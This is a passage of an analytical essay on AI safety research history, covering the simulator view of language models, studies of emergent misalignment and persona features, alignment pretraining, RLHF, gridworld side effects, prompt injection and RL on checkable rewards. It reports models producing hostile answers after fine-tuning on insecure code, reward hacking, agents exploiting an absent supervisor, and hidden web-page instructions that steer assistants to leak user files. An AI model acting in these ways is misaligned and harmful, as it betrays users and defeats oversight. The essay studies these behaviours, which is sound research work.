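An oracle should give true answers, but pretraining favours likely text, so a good predictor will repeat the mistakes people usually make. GPT may also continue a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. janus thought that treating GPT as an oracle led researchers to underestimate it, because a test with one prompt measures only how well that prompt gets the model to attempt the task.

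GPT fits the category of tool somewhat better, since people use it as one. But a tool such as Google Maps has a particular task, and GPT was not trained for any of the tasks people use it for.

Imitation is the earlier concept that comes closest to describing GPT, but researchers who wrote about it usually meant copying one demonstrator, while GPT learns from millions of writers. Most prompts also describe situations that appear nowhere in its training text. janus added that a predictor can outperform the people it learned from, citing the Decision Transformer, which had supposedly matched the best results on some RL tasks after training on random behaviour. A researcher who had run such experiments replied that with random data the model reached only 4% of its performance with expert data. This example doesn't show that a language model can outperform any one writer, though a model may still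 do so by combining what many of them know.

### Simulator and simulacrum

janus called the predictive model a simulator, and called a character or process that appears in its text a simulacrum (plural simulacra). The comparison is with physics. The laws of physics govern everything a student does in an exam, but nobody blames the laws of physics when the student fails. In the same way, a wrong answer from GPT may come from the character it is writing, and a different prompt may produce a character who answers correctly.

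To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text so far describes a situation, and the model supplies the rule for how the situation develops.

Suppose the prompt is "Mara needed to sell the orchard before winter. Her brother Tom had promised their father that he would never let it go. They sat down at the kitchen table." A good model gives a high probability to Mara talking about debts, because a person with her aim probably would. When Tom speaks, the model uses the same parameters but gives a high probability to reasons for keeping the orchard. Either character may plan, bargain or lie.

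Training does not reward the network for either character winning. Suppose this story appears in the training text and, just before the end, the model gives a probability of 3/4 to a sale and 1/4 to Tom keeping the orchard. The penalty is about 0.4 bits if Mara sells and 2 bits if Tom keeps the orchard. It depends on the probability the model gave to the actual ending, so reversing the probabilities would reverse the penalties. If the next chapter moves to another town and both characters disappear, nothing in the training objective favours keeping them.

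janus generalised this as the "prediction orthogonality thesis". A predictive model can depict agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of its own abilities. The name comes from an older claim in safety theory, the orthogonality thesis, that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. A better predictor does not produce only cleverer characters, because it also has to predict foolish ones. The thesis is only partly reassuring. A network without goals of its own can still produce a character with dangerous ones, and that character can do harm once somebody connects its words to real actions.

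### Before and after the essay

Others had seen parts of this earlier. In 2019 the safety researcher Steve Byrnes wrote posts about general AI that might come from self-supervised learning on huge amounts of human data. He warned that a predictor in an interactive setting might start giving manipulative answers, because its output would then affect what it had to predict. A short post from the same year, "Implications of GPT-2", noted that such a system could become superintelligent without being a maximiser of some objective. The philosopher David Chalmers compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents.

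*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, asked how people could use a powerful predictor safely. Conditioning means working out probabilities on the assumption that something is true, and a prompt acts as that assumption. For example, a researcher might give the model the title and date of a future paper that solves a hard problem, and let it predict the rest. But the model also has to allow for different authors:

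$$P(\text{text}) = P(\text{human})\,P(\text{text}\mid\text{human}) + P(\text{AI})\,P(\text{text}\mid\text{AI})$$

If the prompt makes it likely that an AI wrote the paper, the model will probably write what that AI would write, and the AI might be hostile. Hubinger and colleagues therefore looked for prompts that make a human author more likely. janus had a different worry about papers from the future, which was that a model with limited abilities is unlikely to find a solution by writing it in the order a finished article presents it. janus therefore argued that users should have the model predict the process of working the problem out.

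Murray Shanahan and two co-authors described chatbots in similar terms in *Role play with large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2023. Their account lets people say that a chatbot's character is lying without claiming that the network has beliefs. They illustrated it with the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I've thought of something" has an object in mind, but a chatbot need not have chosen one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. Until it names an object, the text is consistent with many characters, each with a different object in mind.

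### A predictor need not resemble what it predicts

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" argues that predicting a person can be harder than being one. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer only had to multiply 89 by 97, but the model is given 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues had already used the fact that multiplying is easier than factoring to show that some human answers are hard to imitate.

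Pretraining can therefore push a model towards abilities that none of the people who wrote its training text had. The mechanism behind the predictions may also be very unlike a human mind, even when the output reads as if a person wrote it. One critic on LessWrong thought this refuted the core of "Simulators", and said that many readers had drawn confident but mistaken conclusions from the essay.

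A defender replied that janus was describing how the text develops, not how the network calculates. A network can produce a convincing character without running a small model of that character's brain. This answers the objection to janus's essay, which had itself denied that a predictor is limited to the abilities of the people whose writing it was trained on. But if the network may work quite differently from its characters, safety researchers can treat a harmless character as only weak evidence that the network is harmless.

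### Whether fine-tuning leaves a single character

janus's essay describes base models, and most people use models that developers have trained further to be one helpful assistant. A critic can argue that after this training the many characters no longer matter and the old idea of an agent fits well enough.

janus discussed part of this problem in a reply to a reader. Developers often give a model a penalty during RL for moving away from its original probabilities. If *β* is the weight of the penalty, *π*<sub>0</sub> the original model and *r* the reward, the best possible result is

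$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

When *β* is 1, this has the same form as Bayes's rule for updating on evidence. The trained model is still a predictor, and the reward serves only as further evidence about which text to expect. But janus noted that Anthropic had used a *β* of about 0.001, which amounts to counting the same evidence a thousand times.

If two answers were equally likely before training and one has a reward 0.01 higher, the probability of the higher-reward answer rises from 50% to about 50.2% when *β* = 1. When *β* = 0.001, the odds in its favour become about 22,000 to 1. Developers stop training before the model reaches this optimum, so the formula does not describe real models exactly. It does show that RL can move a model far from anything it learned by prediction, and only experiments can show how much the model still behaves like a simulator.

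### Emergent misalignment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, which was not designed to test janus's account. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming, each paired with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. For example, it suggested a hitman to someone who was tired of their husband, and wrote that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate of harmful or hostile answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

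In one control, the researchers used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance to teach a class about security, and similar misalignment did not appear. Since the code was identical, the difference must come from what the exchange implies about the assistant. Someone who secretly gives a customer unsafe code is probably malicious, while supplying it for a lesson is probably just helpful. Training on secure code did not cause the misalignment either, nor did training a model to comply with harmful requests.

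Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so the effect doesn't depend on earlier training as an assistant. After fine-tuning, the base model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to place their questions inside a program for a web application to make the comparison.

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features that each respond to a limited range of text. Their method had three steps:

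1. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice, and selected 1,000 whose activity had risen strongly.
2. They added each of these features to the original model's activity to see whether it caused misaligned answers.
3. They subtracted the strongest ones from the fine-tuned models to see whether the misalignment went away.

Ten features worked in both directions. Wang and colleagues call the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

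Researchers also produced broad misalignment with RL, by rewarding a reasoning model for bad advice. A reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a written example, so they suggested that training had drawn on something the model already contained. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. The misalignment was also easy to undo in a model fine-tuned on insecure code, falling close to zero after 35 short training steps on secure code.

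These results suggest that the assistant character did not simply replace the others in GPT-4o, because a small amount of further training could bring back something like a stock villain. But "persona" is the researchers' interpretation of the features, and no single feature would produce exactly the behavior of any of the misaligned models.

Later work traces such features back to pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models with public parameters and raised misalignment to as much as 62% by strengthening single features. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that, early in pretraining, a network forms directions in its activity that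 represent character traits, and that directions taken from an early version of a model still change the behaviour of the finished assistant.

### Whether stories about AI change how AI behaves

If an assistant's character comes from the training text, what people write about AI should affect how AI behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text from which they had removed most discussion of AI. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

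Each model then faced 4,174 situations where an AI could choose between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The table shows the share of bad choices before any further training. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
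|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and this effect carried over to new situations and persisted after training as an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

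After training as assistants, the model with extra stories of bad AI behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text, which is hard to explain if models simply copy the characters they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct a kind of behaviour more easily when the model has a clear representation of it. The good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment. The experiment also used no RL, and it asked models to choose between two described actions, which is much simpler than acting over a long task.

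In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) put the desired character directly into the training text. They added short first-person comments to about 10% of the documents. In these comments, an assistant judges what it has just read by a written set of values. They trained their larger model, which had 3 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens.

The two teams disagree about timing. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as spreading them throughout. After training as an assistant, the rate of bad choices was 15.2% with late documents and 13.2% with documents throughout. Minder and colleagues found that starting early mattered for moral dilemmas, where adding comments from the beginning beat adding the same comments only near the end by about 4 percentage points in their smaller model and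 19 in the larger one. Adding them late was at least as good for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The experiments differ in their documents, tests and later training, so it is not clear which difference matters. Minder and colleagues also found that much of the benefit disappeared if later training did not connect the assistant to the character from pretraining.

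### Anthropic's persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes Claude, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They don't claim the idea is original, and they name janus, Hubinger and Shanahan among those who had it earlier. On this view, a developer who wants to predict the effect of a training example should ask what sort of character would give that response.

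Some of their evidence comes from Claude's behaviour. When the researchers started a Claude model's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Its training as an assistant probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, but a paperclip-making AI is a standard villain in writing about AI risk.

Marks and colleagues also report a result that does not fit a neutral simulator. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to toss a coin and have Claude solve a dice puzzle if it lands heads, or help poison a city's water if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words rather than its own. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 versions of the test, while the base model usually split about evenly between heads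 and tails.

One explanation is that the Assistant's preferences have spread to the other characters. Another is that the network itself now has preferences. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views, from the network being like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims to it being an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. Researchers often draw this agent as a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster behind a friendly mask.

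They also describe a case in between. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events up to 2020. Developers then train it to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob's denial would be honest, but the system would still mislead its user. A developer who examined only the characters' honesty would miss this.

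Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how its assistants behave, but less sure that it fully explains their behavior. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could create goals that belong to no character, though they had not noticed persona selection becoming a less useful explanation during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training.

### Whether the account predicts anything

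Some readers of "Simulators" complained that it only said obvious things, and janus largely agreed. A more serious complaint is that the account can explain almost any behaviour after the fact, because some character would have behaved that way. Marks and colleagues are open to this complaint when they attribute mistakes no person would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to the limits of the author rather than to the character. That is plausible, but it makes the account harder to refute. Emergent misalignment surprised the people who discovered it, and the explanation in terms of characters came later.

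The study by Tice and colleagues is a better test, because they started from the simulator account (they credit janus as an influence) and could have found that 1% of the training text made no difference. The account correctly predicted that good examples would help, but not that bad examples would have so little effect or that their effect would reverse after later training. So far, it helps predict the direction of some effects but not their size.

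### What researchers could now ask

In the older frame, researchers start by asking what an AI system wants. For a base model the obvious answer is "to predict text", and reasoning from that answer leads to mistakes, such as expecting the model to resist being switched off. On janus's account, researchers can ask about the network and the character separately. They can ask which characters a model has learned, what makes it switch between them, and what a training example implies about the character who would write it.

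A model that learns characters from text may imitate the treacherous AI in a story, while an agent with a fixed goal would treat the story only as information about what people imagine. Researchers who thought only in terms of agents therefore had little reason to vary the stories in the training text and measure the effect.

This supports the agent-frame explanation's claim that categories affect what people study, but it is weaker evidence about the agendas of 2014–2016. Byrnes was writing about powerful predictors in the year GPT-2 appeared, without janus's vocabulary, and GPT-3 changed janus's mind. For both, a working model seems to have mattered more than a new concept. The agent frame probably did more harm later, between GPT-3 in 2020 and "Simulators" in 2022, when researchers had the evidence but lacked a good description of it.

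## How the omission affected later alignment research

If safety researchers in 2016 had expected language models, they would probably have tried their methods on text sooner. They would have spent less time on agents in small simulated worlds, and more on what a model absorbs from its training text and what users can make it do. The history from 2017 to 2022 suggests that they lost less than one might think, because one of the main methods they designed for RL agents also suited language models very well.

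### Learning from human preferences

*Concrete Problems* had suggested training a model to predict reward from a limited number of human evaluations. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made a version of this work a year later. They wanted to teach tasks such as scrambling an egg, for which nobody can easily write a reward function. Three processes run side by side:

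1. An agent acts, and RL adjusts it to earn more of the reward that a second network, the reward model, predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip.
3. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices.

If the reward model gives two clips total rewards of *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub>, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

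$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 points means 95%.

Christiano and colleagues trained agents that never saw the true reward, and people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary RL on eight simulated robot tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned a good deal on most of the seven games but never got past the first level of Q*bert. The reward model also needed new comparisons throughout training. When it learned only from comparisons made at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

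Work on games continued after GPT-1. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), which added human demonstrations to the method, came out five months later. Atari suited this research because each game has a true score, which researchers could use to check what the reward model had learned and to simulate human judgements instead of collecting them from people.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text. They started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and asked labellers to choose the best of four continuations. For cheerful or vividly descriptive writing, 5,000 such choices were enough. Summarisation went less well, and after 60,000 choices the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written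 ones 96% of the time, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the post to the model's summary. Copying kept the summaries accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copying because that was quick to check. *Concrete Problems* had warned about this kind of gap between what people can easily check and what they want.

A programming mistake reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty that kept the text natural. Labellers had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model, which trained while the researchers were asleep, learned to write only sexually explicit text.

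To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to whatever tasks users requested. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, GPT-3's output contained made-up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT's 21%. The table shows what the method was used for, but its results use different measures and so don't show a steady improvement.

| Year | What the method trained | Human judgements | Result |
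|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Simulated robots | 700 comparisons per task | Nearly matched RL with the true reward |
| 2017 | Atari players | 5,500 comparisons per game | Matched or beat RL on some games, fell short on others |
| 2019 | GPT-2, for style | 5,000 choices among four texts | Labellers preferred it to the original model 86–88% of the time |
| 2019 | GPT-2, for summaries | 60,000 choices among four texts | Accurate summaries, mostly copied |
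| 2022 | GPT-3, for instructions | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | Labellers preferred it to GPT-3 85% of the time |

The basic procedure hardly changed in five years, but the network that researchers started from changed more. The robot had to learn how to move from scratch by trial and error, while GPT-3 already had most of the skills it needed. Pretraining therefore made the method much more useful than the Atari results suggested.

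Researchers took 27 months to go from training robots with human feedback to training GPT-2 with it, but no GPT model existed for the first year, and GPT-2 was only seven months old when Ziegler and colleagues published. Expecting language models would therefore have saved little time. Paul Christiano later recalled that by 2017 he already expected the method to work well on language models, and that this influenced his priorities at OpenAI, though he had not said so clearly in public. But he also admitted that in 2018 and 2019 he had wrongly expected RL to use most of the computation in training advanced systems, as it had for game-playing programs.

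### Side effects and safe exploration

Other work for RL agents was harder to reuse. Amodei and colleagues had proposed studying side effects in a toy world with a simple goal and many vases to avoid. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of such worlds, in which an agent moves around a small grid. The agent sees a reward, and a hidden score measures what the designers wanted.

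In one world, a box blocks the way to the goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that pushing the box straight ahead, where the agent can't get it back, earns a reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, while a detour that keeps the box movable earns 43 on both. In another world, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns a reward of 47 and the longer route earns 41, but the shortcut's hidden score is 17. Leike and colleagues tested two recent RL agents, and neither solved the set of worlds satisfactorily.

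One proposed remedy was an impact penalty, which makes an agent pay for changing the world more than its task requires. A version called attainable utility preservation gives the agent an extra goal that has nothing to do with the task, and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue that goal:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\lvert Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)\rvert$$

*R* is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. *Q* measures how well the agent could do at the extra goal afterwards, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose trapping the box changes *Q* by 8, the detour leaves it unchanged, and λ is 0.5. The penalty for trapping the box is then 4 points, which is more than the 2 points the agent gains by it, so the agent takes the detour without having been told that boxes matter.

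Making the side-effect penalty work outside tiny grids took years. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules, and described side effects as "a large and unsolved problem". In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), which came out within weeks of the GPT-3 paper, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli got the penalty to work on four SafeLife tasks. To their surprise, it worked with a single randomly generated extra goal.

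Impact penalties are meant for a system that doesn't know which changes people object to. A language model's training text includes many examples of such changes, such as broken vases, so a user can simply ask it to be careful. The model may not comply, but that is a separate problem from not knowing what people object to. Safe exploration was even less relevant to pretraining, because a model that learns from existing text takes no risky actions while it learns. InstructGPT did explore during RL, but only by producing draft answers.

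Language models that operate computers have made some of these problems relevant again. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests these models on the gridworlds, including one where an agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make them all look watered. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* turns five of the gridworlds into office tasks, such as migrating a database. So far, the test problems have stayed useful longer than the algorithms researchers developed to solve them.

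### The agent picture after GPT-1

In November 2018, five months after GPT-1, Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a new agenda for creating agents that behave as their users intend. They proposed learning a reward model from users' feedback and using it to train an agent with RL. Agents already trained this way would help people judge results they could not evaluate alone. If an agent wrote a fantasy novel, for example, others might summarise the plot and check the grammar for the human judge.

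Leike and colleagues noted that existing video and prose contain a lot of information about human intentions. They suggested using it for unsupervised pretraining, which they mentioned briefly in parentheses, or paying people to annotate the data. They estimated that annotating every full-length film in a large database would cost about $50 million. They also judged imitation learning "unlikely to be competitive" in the longer term, because an imitator can do no better than the people it copies.

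"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) appeared after GPT-1 and still treated AI systems as agents, which is good evidence that this view outlasted the first GPT model. But GPT-1 needed labelled examples for every task, so it gave researchers only a modest reason to change course. The agent view also did less damage than one might expect, because researchers who held it could still develop a method that worked on language models. Jan Leike, the paper's first author, later co-led the team that made InstructGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues cite the paper as part of the motivation for that work.

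### Problems the agendas did not name

Some problems of language models had no heading of their own in any of the three agendas.

Language models can be attacked through instructions hidden in the text they read. For example, a web page that an assistant is summarising may contain a line telling it to send the user's files to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the page as one stream of text, and may obey the instruction in the page. Distributional shift covers this only loosely, since an attacker chooses the input. Amodei and colleagues had excluded security from their paper, while supporting work on it elsewhere. The 2018 DeepMind agenda came closer to addressing the problem. It suggested giving an agent its instructions through a separate channel, which would be harder to fake than instructions in what the agent observes. Ordinary language models have no such channel.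 Christiano recalled arguing in 2016 that attacks on machine-learning systems would probably be the first sign of serious trouble, and that alignment researchers should adopt a security mindset.

Language models sometimes invent answers and state them confidently. InstructGPT, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, replied that there were many theories. *Concrete Problems* could have covered much of this under distributional shift, where it warned of confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Scalable oversight covers another part, because labellers may reward an answer they cannot check. But neither heading identifies the cause in a base model, which is that training on prediction favours whatever people would plausibly write, even on familiar subjects.

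Experiments with invented documents about AI have since shown that the text used to pretrain a model can affect how it behaves as an assistant. *Concrete Problems* uses its nearest phrase, "poorly curated training data", for a system that has the right objective but makes bad decisions because it learned too little or the wrong things. A model that picks up a villain's manner from fiction may have learned the fiction correctly, so no existing heading really fits this problem.

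Ouyang and colleagues called obedience to harmful requests perhaps the greatest limitation of their InstructGPT models. When they asked for maximally biased text, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. *Concrete Problems* defined an accident as a result the designer did not intend, which could be stretched to include this case. But its examples concern systems that fail to do what someone wants, whereas InstructGPT was doing what the user asked.

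All four problems arise because a general model reads and writes text for people its developers will never meet. Researchers in 2016 could have identified at least two of them, hidden instructions and harmful requests, by briefly discussing such a system, without running any experiments.

### Understanding values and caring about them

The sharpest dispute about the older agendas is over what language models' grasp of human values says about them. In 2023 Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who co-wrote MIRI's 2024 report) argued that it counts against older claims by MIRI. His argument can be set out as follows:

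1. MIRI's older writing treated it as a major difficulty to specify what people value in a form that a machine could use.
2. GPT-4 can judge in ordinary language whether an outcome is good, about as well as most people can.
3. Developers can use such judgements to train or check other systems, so they now have much of the specification that seemed to be missing.
4. This part of alignment has therefore turned out easier than MIRI suggested, and MIRI should say so.

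Barnett did not claim that a model that understands values must also care about them. Rob Bensinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky replied on these lines:

1. MIRI always expected a sufficiently advanced AI to understand people and predict what they would say.
2. A system can predict what people want without wanting it too.
3. MIRI's main concern was how to get the right content into a system's goals.
4. GPT-4's understanding is therefore what MIRI expected, and leaves the main problem where it was.

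Both sides discuss an old thought experiment of Yudkowsky's in which someone asks a wish-granting machine to get their mother out of a burning building, and it blows up the building, throwing her body clear. Barnett's supporters say nobody worries about GPT-4 misunderstanding a request like that. Bensinger answers that the machine in the story could have been excellent at conversation, and its maker would still have had to give it the right goal.

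Barnett and his critics, Bensinger and Yudkowsky, agree that GPT-4 understands a good deal about human values and that understanding values is not the same as caring about them. They disagree about whether MIRI had treated specifying values as a separate obstacle, and about how much it matters when a machine comes to understand them. If a machine understands human values years before it is superintelligent, its makers can use it to grade the behaviour of other systems while they can still correct those systems. They may have no such chance if the understanding comes only with superintelligence. Bensinger has conceded that language ability came earlier than he and Yudkowsky predicted, which matters more to Barnett's argument than Bensinger allows.

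They also disagree about what to conclude from models' good behaviour. Barnett thinks it is significant that fairly simple human feedback produced models that mostly do what people mean, have few bad side effects and handle ethical dilemmas sensibly. Even if the method eventually fails, he argues, it matters a great deal whether it fails below or above human ability. One critic replied that he had expected all of this. He thinks human feedback will fail when systems pursue goals over long periods and understand their own situation, and that the failure will not come from systems taking requests too literally. If he is right, a well-behaved chatbot is weak evidence about how those systems will behave.

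MIRI has the better case about its central claim, since the 2014 agenda explicitly separated an AI's understanding from its motivation. Barnett's argument is stronger against the wider field. His example was a 2019 post by Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov about a household robot that might break a vase while cleaning. The post set aside robustness and distributional shift, and treated the difficulty of writing down everything people care about as a problem in itself. Shah replied that when he joined the field in late 2017 he saw the task as writing a utility function for an AI, and that this was "clearly wrong" in hindsight. He had largely changed his mind by mid-2019. He also warned against reading too much into papers of the time, because reviewers might reject a paper motivated by the safety of very advanced AI.

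Leike and colleagues wrote in DeepMind's 2018 agenda that alignment might be easier for agents that had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation, because people could then explain what they wanted in those terms. Someone who expected language models could have built a research programme around this idea, which Barnett later emphasised.

### How much the omission cost

If safety researchers had known in 2016 that language models were coming, they would probably have started work on the problems specific to those models about a year earlier, though anything from a few months to three years is defensible. The omission barely delayed work on preference learning. Research on hidden instructions and on the influence of training data could have started in earnest with GPT-2 in 2019. Researchers outside AI safety made up for some of the delay. A 2019 study cited by Ziegler and colleagues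 found inconsistencies in 30% of machine-written summaries, and by 2021 another group had reduced harmful output by removing documents from the pretraining text.

Misdirected effort is even harder to measure, because nobody has counted how researchers spent their time. Perhaps a fifth (plausibly 5% to 40%) of the experimental safety work from 2017 to 2020 went into methods that helped little with language models. The estimate excludes MIRI's theoretical work, which its researchers would probably have continued anyway.

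These figures overstate the delay caused by the omission, because they compare what happened with perfect foresight, which nobody had. If text prediction had seemed in 2016 to have a one in ten chance of becoming the dominant approach, it would have been reasonable to devote perhaps a tenth of the field's effort to preparing for it. A few people thinking about large text predictors from 2016 might have saved several months, not the full year.

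Foresight might also have done harm. A prominent safety agenda predicting that large text models would become generally capable could have encouraged companies to build them sooner, and Ziegler and colleagues expected their own method to make language models more capable as well as safer. The estimate of wasted effort also depends on what developers build next. If they return to training agents mainly by reward, some of the work on side effects and safe exploration will turn out to have been early rather than wasted, and the lower end of the range will be more accurate.

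## Whether reward-trained agents have returned

The different-purpose explanation implies that the problems in the agendas would arise however developers trained advanced AI. This was hard to check in 2022, when the best-known systems were chatbots that answered one request at a time. Developers now use RL to train language models to solve long problems and operate software, and these systems are much closer to what the agendas described.

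### How DeepSeek trained a model on checkable answers

Much of this change comes from RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answer, so nobody has to rate it. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant way to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI described the method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, and applied RL directly, without fine-tuning the model on demonstrations. The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, but DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. It rewarded the model, called R1-Zero, for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places, regardless of how it reasoned.

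Each training step went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. A program gave each of the 512 answers a reward.
3. The training software compared each answer's reward, *r<sub>i</sub>*, with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

4. It then adjusted the model to make answers with a positive *A<sub>i</sub>* more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

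Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every answer scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, generating about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the model's share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average competitor's score. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, although DeepSeek had not rewarded the model for checking its work.

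All this depended on pretraining. A model that gets a question right 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of producing at least one right answer in 16 attempts, so it usually has something to learn from. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is under 2%. DeepSeek notes that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero had therefore probably read plenty of step-by-step reasoning before RL began.

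R1-Zero's outputs mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek added demonstrations, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples and used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. R1 therefore combines pretraining, imitation, preference learning and checkable rewards.

### Whether RL adds ability or brings it out

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that RL of this kind mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If the model has a probability *p* of success on each attempt,

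$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, a measure called pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%, but the average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50% because the trained model can no longer solve the second problem.

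Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The table shows its scores on problems it had not trained on.

| RL training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

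With many attempts at the 2024 AIME, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. A version that other researchers had trained with RL solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Lucky guesses could explain some of the base model's successes, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for most of them.

They suggest that the cause is a difference between language and games. A program can learn Go or an Atari game from scratch, but a language model has so many possible outputs that random text would almost never earn a reward. RL on language therefore has to start from answers that pretraining has made likely, and it tends to strengthen those instead of finding new ones.

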